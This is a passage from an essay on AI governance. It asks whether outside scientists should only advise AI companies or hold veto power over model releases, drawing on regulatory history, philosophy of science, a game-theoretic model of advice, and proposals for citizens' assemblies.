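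Expertise may do more good when it is spread through management. In the 2016 review *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, all but one of the studies found that clinicians in leadership roles, including roles below chief executive, improved the quality of care. The review also cites research suggesting that doctors without managerial training may be worse at handling money. A hospital can therefore benefit from its doctors' knowledge without making one of them chief executive, and the case for choosing a doctor over a good manager remains unproven.

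### Which decisions suit expert power

The table compares these decisions with the release of a frontier AI model.

| Decision | Goal | Who sets the goal | When outsiders can see a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Low and stable inflation | Usually elected politicians | Within a few years, from published figures |
| Running a hospital | Good care within a budget | The hospital's board | Within a few years, from disputed measures |
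| Recombinant DNA experiments | Preventing harm from altered organisms | Scientists at first, then the NIH | Perhaps only after an escape |
| Reactor licences before 1975 | Safe reactors, and more of them | Congress | Perhaps only after an accident |
| Releasing a frontier AI model | A useful, profitable and safe product | Mostly the company | Perhaps only after serious harm |

Central banking has the strongest record and the clearest goal. Acemoglu and colleagues chose to study central banks partly because their success can be judged by whether inflation falls, which makes it easier to assess than that of most reforms. Central bankers rarely choose the goal themselves, and if they set interest rates badly, they can change them at the next meeting. The Atomic Energy Commission had two conflicting goals, and the public could not see how it balanced them. These are more likely reasons for its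 failure than a lack of expertise.

Releasing an AI model looks more like licensing a reactor. Someone has to weigh the model's usefulness in medicine or programming against the chance that it helps an attacker, and knowing how it works does not settle how much risk other people should bear. The result is also hard to measure, because the worst accidents are rare. Suppose one company's policy carries a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year and a more careful company's carries 0.2%. The first company still has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 98% for the second, so the public would learn very little from such a decade about which company had the better experts. A release also cannot be reversed the way an interest rate change can, once the model's files are on thousands of computers.

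Some smaller decisions about AI are better suited to expert power. If a legislature or a board of directors set how often a safeguard may fail, specialists could decide whether a particular model met that standard, and their ruling could bind the company. They would have independence over instruments but not goals, much like the biologists who matched experiments to levels of containment. The arrangement would be weaker than central banking in one respect. A central bank's critics can usually check inflation in figures from a separate statistics office, while an AI company's critics still depend mostly on tests that the company ran or allowed others to run.

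## Arguments for and against keeping advice and power apart

Most companies and governments ask scientists for advice and let someone else decide, although experts sometimes use power well. Defenders of this separation argue that one party should answer for the result, that people trust advisers who have nothing to gain, and that nobody should review their own work. They also argue that scientists can establish facts but have no mandate to make choices for everyone else. Only this last argument is specific to scientists, since the others would apply equally to accountants or generals.

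### Who answers for the result

Suppose a chief executive and a panel of biologists both approve a model, and a terrorist then uses it to make a pathogen. The chief executive can say that the biologists cleared the model, and the biologists can reply that they relied on the company's tests. A court or a board of directors would struggle to punish either fairly. If the biologists had only advised, the chief executive alone would be responsible for the decision, and might have taken more care beforehand. Under AGMAI's founding text, each company is also responsible for its own decisions.

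But responsibility does little good unless someone can enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could accept full responsibility for a disaster and keep his job. Paying damages does little for people who have died. Power can also be divided without making it unclear who is responsible. When the FDA approves a drug, the manufacturer answers for the drug and the agency answers for the approval. A panel with a veto could likewise answer for each decision to use it or not, if it recorded its reasons.

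Separation can also leave the advisers answering to nobody. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, asked in *Watching the Watchers* (2013) who holds advisers to the high standards of evidence and reason that they are supposed to demand of politicians. Other scientists could do this by criticising the advice, but not if a company keeps it private.

### Advisers with nothing to gain

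An executive who can't follow a virologist's reasoning has to decide whether to trust the virologist. A scientist who runs a project has a reason to call it safe, and a rival who hopes to take it over has a reason to call it dangerous. An outsider who gains nothing from either answer is easier to trust.

Scientists who testify to the US Congress depend on being trusted to be objective. According to one author's account on Rorotoko, members of Congress first praise the witnesses' objectivity and then try to lure them into recommending a policy. A witness who recommends one may lose the reputation that earned the invitation.

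These witnesses, however, are believable because they have no stake in the outcome, not because they lack power. A judge has power over a lawsuit, yet the losing side can still accept the ruling if the judge has no interest in who wins. An adviser without power may still own shares in the company. The argument is therefore a good reason for strict rules on advisers' financial interests, but a weak reason to deny a disinterested scientist a veto. A part-time adviser who loses nothing by being wrong may also not read a long safety report carefully.

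### Reviewing one's own work

People overlook mistakes in their own work and are embarrassed to admit the ones they find. An engineer who designed a safeguard knows why it ought to work and may never try the attack that defeats it. The Atomic Energy Commission had this problem on a larger scale when it both promoted and licensed reactors.

This is an argument for separating the people who make something from the people who check it. Outside scientists are usually checkers, so it supports letting them delay a model they did not build. It also implies that they should not design what they will later check. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee designed a safeguard and then judged whether it made a model fit for release, the committee would be reviewing its own work.

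The best argument against separation is that a separate body of checkers knows less about the work and responds more slowly. In the early 1980s Congress asked whether agencies that regulate toxic chemicals should leave the science to a separate organisation. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended against it in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Its committee looked at how four agencies worked and found "no clear advantage of one administrative structure over another". It expected a separate organisation to be less responsive to the regulators' needs and to disrupt communication between scientists and officials.

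Moving the scientists would also not have fixed the lack of data, which the committee considered the basic problem. At the time, scientists had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known chemicals to see whether they caused cancer. The committee instead wanted the agencies to put their assumptions in writing and independent scientists to review each major assessment.

The committee admitted that its comparison depended on judgement, because the agencies differed in many ways. Its conclusion also applies less well to companies. An AI company sells the models it assesses, so it has a stronger reason to underestimate their dangers than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which does not sell the chemicals it assesses. Outside review is a good start for such a company, but it may not be enough if the company can ignore the reviewers.

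### Facts and choices

The National Research Council also gave the argument about facts and values its classic form. It divided regulation into risk assessment, which uses evidence to work out how a hazard affects people's health, and risk management, which weighs the possible responses and picks one. A risk assessment has up to four steps:

- Hazard identification: does the chemical cause cancer, for example?
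- Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of cancer change with the dose?
- Exposure assessment: how much of the chemical do people take in?
- Risk characterisation: how large is the resulting danger, and how uncertain is the estimate?

Toxicologists can answer these questions, but they have no special authority to decide how many cancers to tolerate in return for cheaper paper. That choice needs a mandate, for example from an elected legislature. Likewise, biologists can estimate how much an AI model would help a novice make a pathogen, but someone else has to decide how much help is acceptable. The Council wanted agencies to maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two tasks, even if the same agency did both.

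The Council knew that the distinction was not perfectly clear. Researchers usually test chemicals on animals at high doses, so an assessor must choose a mathematical curve to estimate what low doses do to people. The evidence often fits several curves, and a cautious assessor may choose a different curve than one who worries about the cost of regulation. The Council called such choices "risk assessment policy". It recommended uniform guidelines that would settle many of them in advance and make it harder to choose a curve to get a desired result for a particular chemical.

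Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, thinks values reach further into the science than this. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) starts from "inductive risk", the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, published in 1978. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and examined slides of the females' livers for tumours. Pathologists later read the same slides twice more, once for the EPA and once at the request of the paper industry, whose mills faced dioxin rules. The table gives the number of rats judged to have liver tumours at each reading.

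| Daily dose, in billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight | Dow, 1978 | For the EPA, 1980 | For the paper industry, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Nobody had repeated the experiment, so the differences came entirely from how the pathologists classified what they saw. The 1990 team used a newer classification system, which may explain some of its lower counts. But its seven members still disagreed on many of the slides and settled those by majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after this last reading.

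Douglas's argument applies even to honest pathologists, who still have to put each borderline slide in one category or the other. Calling all of them harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be and puts the public at risk, while calling all of them cancerous may burden industry with needless rules. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this problem, because dioxin had visibly damaged the livers at the two higher doses. A bigger study would have reduced both kinds of error, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

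Staff who test AI models face similar borderline cases. If a model gives a vague but partly useful answer about a pathogen, they have to decide whether that counts as dangerous help. By the time the chief executive sees the result, the testers have made many small choices about which mistakes matter more.

Douglas's survey *Values in Science* describes two proposals by other philosophers to keep such choices out of science. Richard Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave others to accept or reject hypotheses. Richard Rudner had already argued that scientists who do this must still decide whether the evidence for a probability is good enough. Isaac Levi wanted every scientist to follow the same rules of inference, whatever the social consequences of an error. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) defend the argument from inductive risk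 against a critic who rejected it as applied to risk assessment. They think research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Jeffrey's proposal is still useful in practice. A panel that reports "four of seven pathologists saw a tumour" leaves more of the choice to the decision-maker than one that reports "tumour". But no panel can pass on every small judgement, so some of the choice always remains with the scientists.

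Jasanoff's objection concerns who decides what counts as science. In *The Fifth Branch*, she examined the scientists who advise American health and environmental agencies and described them as a "fifth branch of government". In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, a summary of her work, she explains that scientists and officials create the boundary between science and policy as they give and receive advice. Whoever classifies a question as technical or as policy decides whether it goes to the scientists or the officials. The FDA had this kind of control over aducanumab when it based its approval on a different question from the one its committee had answered.

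The argument about mandates still holds against these objections in a weaker form. Scientists cannot avoid every value judgement, but they can state the important ones and let someone with a mandate decide how much harm to accept. This only partly supports leaving the decision to executives, because a chief executive has no mandate from the public either. Shareholders' authority to let a company risk their money does not extend to risking other people's lives.

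### Four roles for an adviser

If facts and values are hard to separate, advisers need some other guide to how far they should go. The political scientist Roger Pielke proposed four roles, which differ in their views of science and of democracy. A review in American Scientist explains the two views of democracy. In one, which Pielke names after James Madison, scientists are one interest group among many. In the other, which he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts make the options clear so that others can choose. Suppose a company is considering the release of a model that knows a lot about viruses:

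- A pure scientist publishes research on viruses and offers the company no advice.
- A science arbiter answers a factual question, such as whether the model helps novices grow a virus.
- An issue advocate argues for one choice, such as cancelling the release.
- An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out several choices, such as release, delay or access for hospitals only, with the likely results of each.

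Of Pielke's four roles for experts, the honest broker fits best with keeping advice and power apart, because the company still makes the choice but knows more about it. According to The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, Pielke thinks democracy needs all four roles, and defines the honest broker as someone with no stake in the outcome. He is most critical of "stealth" advocates, who claim to give only the facts while steering the decision. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* reports that he accused the UN's climate panel of doing this.

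*Making sense of science in policy and politics*, by Pielke, also argues that one person can hardly be a science arbiter or an honest broker on a heated political question, because everyone has biases, experts may disagree about what the science shows, and nobody knows everything relevant. These reasons favour a committee whose members disagree with each other, rather than a single trusted scientist such as Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's adviser.

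Even a committee has to choose which options to list. If a company asks "how should we release this model?", an honest broker who answers only that question will leave out the option of not releasing it. AGMAI avoided this by openly advocating an end to the tests and then advising labs that meant to continue them. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, a later discussion of Pielke's roles, asks whether "thoughtful partisans" might be a better model. When advisers are open about their partisanship, listeners at least know which way to adjust the advice.

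### How much advice can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) worked out how much information survives that adjustment when an adviser knows the facts, the decision-maker doesn't, and the two want somewhat different things.

Suppose a company must choose how long to delay a model. The right delay is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 100 days, and the adviser knows it but the company does not. The company's loss is the square of its error, measured on a scale where 100 days is 1, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The adviser is more cautious than the company and always wants a delay longer than the right one by an amount b, which is 0.05, or five days, in this example.

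If the company believed whatever number the adviser gave, the adviser would add five days. The company would expect this and subtract five, the adviser would then add more, and exact numbers would soon become meaningless. But the company can still believe the adviser about a broad category, such as "short" or "long", because exaggerating would mean jumping to the next category, which would usually produce a longer delay than even the adviser wants.

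For this to work, an adviser at the border between two categories must be indifferent between them, so each category must be 4b wider than the one before. With N categories, the extra widths add up to 2N(N−1)b. They must fit within a scale of length 1, so the maximum number of categories is the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b < 1. If b = 0.05, the extra widths total 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so at most three categories are possible.

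The three categories run from 0 to 13 days, from 13 to 47, and from 47 to 100. The company responds by choosing the middle of whichever one it hears, about 7, 30 or 73 days. Its average loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3,

which comes to about 0.016, equivalent to a typical error of 13 days. If the company had simply let the adviser decide, the delay would always have been five days too long, for a loss of only 0.05² = 0.0025.

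With b = 0.3, even two categories would need 1.2, so the company would not believe anything the adviser said. It chooses 50 days regardless of the advice and loses 0.083 on average. Letting the adviser decide would now be slightly worse, because the delay would always be 30 days too long and the company would lose 0.09.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, generalised this comparison, concluding that a decision-maker should hand the decision to a better-informed expert unless their aims differ too much relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the example, handing over the decision is better than asking for advice until the difference in aims, b, reaches 1/√12, or about 29 days. Advice already conveys nothing once b reaches 25 days. So any adviser whose aims are close enough to the company's to give useful advice can also be trusted with the decision.

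This is a serious challenge to separation, because the company keeps control over the choice but loses much of the information it needs to choose well. Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the decision-maker worse off than handing the decision entirely to the expert, unless their aims differ to an extreme degree. An expert who expects a veto will shape proposals to get past it, so the proposals reveal less of what the expert knows.

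Dessein's result has exceptions. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the junior's reports, which can make the junior more willing to be truthful. For some differences in aims, the minister does better this way than by handing over the decision. Handing over the decision may also have no advantage when the only choice is yes or no. The adviser can then usefully recommend only one or the other, and a company that follows the recommendation gets the same result as if the adviser had decided.

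The model also leaves out much of what makes real advice persuasive. A biologist can show the company the data instead of relying on its trust, and an adviser who exaggerates once may not be believed again. Real advisers also don't know everything relevant, and executives know some of it themselves. The numbers are therefore not estimates for any real company, but they show why a company might learn little from an honest expert whose aims it distrusts.

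### When the company's aims differ from the public's

So far we have assumed that the company wants exactly the right delay and that the adviser is biased. Many critics of AI companies believe instead that outside scientists want roughly what the public wants and that the companies are in too much of a hurry.

Suppose the adviser wants the delay that is best for the public, and the company wants one that is shorter by c. Their preferences differ by the same amount as before, so the adviser can use the same categories. But the company now chooses a delay that is c shorter than the middle of each category, which adds c² to the public's loss. If the adviser made the decision, the public's loss would be zero.

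| Whose aims differ from the public's | Size of the difference | Public's loss if the company decides after advice | Public's loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's | 5 days | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| The adviser's | 30 days | 0.083 | 0.09 |
| The company's | 5 days | 0.018 | 0 |
| The company's | 30 days | 0.173 | 0 |

The last row reverses the conclusion for a large difference. The public does slightly better if the company keeps the decision when the adviser is 30 days too cautious, but far better if the adviser makes it when the company is 30 days too hasty.

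However, the company will not volunteer to hand over the decision, because by its own aims it loses 0.09 by giving it up and only 0.083 by keeping it. It would give up the decision if the difference were only five days, but that is when the public has least to gain. So if the company's aims are the problem, someone else has to move the power, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did to some extent at OpenAI.

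Hiring an adviser who agrees more with the company would not help the public either. If the adviser also wanted a delay that was 30 days too short, the company would trust the advice completely and choose that delay. The public would still lose 0.09, even though the advice was fully informative.

Some evidence suggests that the companies and the public want different things. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from that year, in which 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, and none measured how long the public would delay a particular model. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also called for a slower pace in September. If they meant it, competition may have kept their companies moving faster than they wanted, but the effect on the public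 would be much the same.

Dessein's finding about vetoes has different implications for the public, which has in effect already left decisions about AI to the companies, which know more. On this reasoning, a safety committee with a veto is worth having mainly if the companies' aims are very different from the public's. Someone who fears a catastrophe will think they are. But the model was not built for catastrophes, since it treats the worst possible mistake as just a larger version of an ordinary one.

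### The case against separation

The most obvious objection to giving scientists only an advisory role is that executives can ignore them, as OpenAI ignored AGMAI's request to stop testing. Defenders of the separation can answer that advice is harder to ignore when executives have a duty to respond to it, and that executives who must obey a panel will try to fill it with allies. But scientists who foresee a disaster can't prevent it by advice alone, and a right to delay the decision would give them a chance to prevent it.

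Advisers can also give a company credibility it has not earned. Jasanoff observed that scientific advice helps legitimize public decisions, and it can do the same for commercial ones, as it did for the cigarette companies with their advisory board. The company gains this credibility when it announces the famous names, before they have given any advice, and can decide later whether to listen to them.

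Advisers can reduce this problem by refusing to let the company use their names in its advertising and by saying in advance what would make them resign. The credit is also sometimes deserved, because a company that invites strong critics and acts on what they say has earned some trust. But outsiders see the invitation long before they can tell whether the company has acted on the criticism.

Finally, separation allows scientists to disown results that they foresaw. An adviser who expects a company to misuse a reassuring report can write it anyway and later say that the company made the decision. The philosopher Ernan McMullin held that the people who apply a theory, not scientists, should weigh its practical consequences. Douglas replied that this would excuse scientists from a moral responsibility that everyone else has. People act on what scientists tell them because it comes from scientists,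 so scientists should consider what will happen if they are wrong. In her later survey, she describes this as a duty to be neither reckless nor negligent.

A fair rule would hold advisers responsible for the quality and clarity of their advice, and for speaking up when they see the decision-maker misrepresent it, but not for a choice they argued against. Under this rule, Sidney Drell was right to correct the Pentagon's account of his committee's advice on missile defence. Blaming advisers for whatever an executive does would go too far. Members of SAGE received abuse and threats over decisions that ministers had made.

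### Letting citizens set the pace

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, prefers to put the largest questions about AI to a citizens' assembly rather than let scientists or companies settle them. The assembly's members are chosen by lot to resemble the wider population, and they hear from experts, deliberate and then make recommendations. In an October podcast, *Public Participation in AI Governance With Hélène Landemore* (2026), she discussed why elected officials should not settle these questions alone either. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an earlier case for citizens' assemblies.

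In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, apply the idea to how fast companies should develop AI. They argue that the AI race is a "stag hunt". In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each can catch a hare alone, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and leaves only out of fear that someone else will.

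Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down, a company that races gets 2 whatever its rival does, and a company that slows down alone gets nothing. Each company should then slow down only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above two-thirds. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be the better choice even for a company certain that its rival would slow down. If Landemore and Tang are right about the game, the companies need good reason to trust one another, not a world government to force them to slow down.

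For this they need a way to verify what the others are doing, and a witness everyone believes. Independent evaluators inside the companies could provide verification. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators engaged by a company to judge it by its own risk thresholds could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

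A month earlier, Landemore had set out a way to consult the whole world in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want AI to do and what it should never do, and produce a draft "constitution" within months. People would then debate the draft with one another online. Finally, citizens' assemblies around the world, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the text.

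Parts of this have precedents. In 2022 Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for small-group discussions about bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic worked with a nonprofit to collect principles from about 1,000 Americans, and found that a model trained on them was less biased in some respects. Neither company let the participants decide whether or when to release a model.

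Landemore acknowledges the weaknesses. Chatbot users do not represent humanity, and the chatbots that would summarise their views often express more extreme values than most people do. The companies would also control the first stage of a process meant to restrain them, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that she and Tang demanded in September.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, proposes a narrower job for assemblies. It argues that they are well suited to saying how much risk a society should accept and to judging afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. Working out why a model broke into another company's servers suits them poorly, because it takes speed, specialist knowledge and access to dangerous details. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set beforehand, much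 as some central banks choose their instruments but not their goals.

How fast to develop AI is partly a question of values and partly a technical question. An assembly could decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe was too high, but it would need scientists to tell it whether a particular training run exceeded that limit. Those scientists would make the same kind of borderline judgements as the pathologists who read the rat slides, and the assembly would be no better than a chief executive at checking those judgements.

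The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, and should study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. An assembly disbands after a limited time, whereas a union, party or campaign group still exists if a company later breaks its promise.

Landemore accepts that nobody could enforce her global constitution in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades, and suggests that countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint research or computer chips. Unless governments impose such penalties, the assembly would be an advisory body that a company could ignore as easily as it could ignore nine mathematicians, although the assembly would have a better claim to speak for the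 public.
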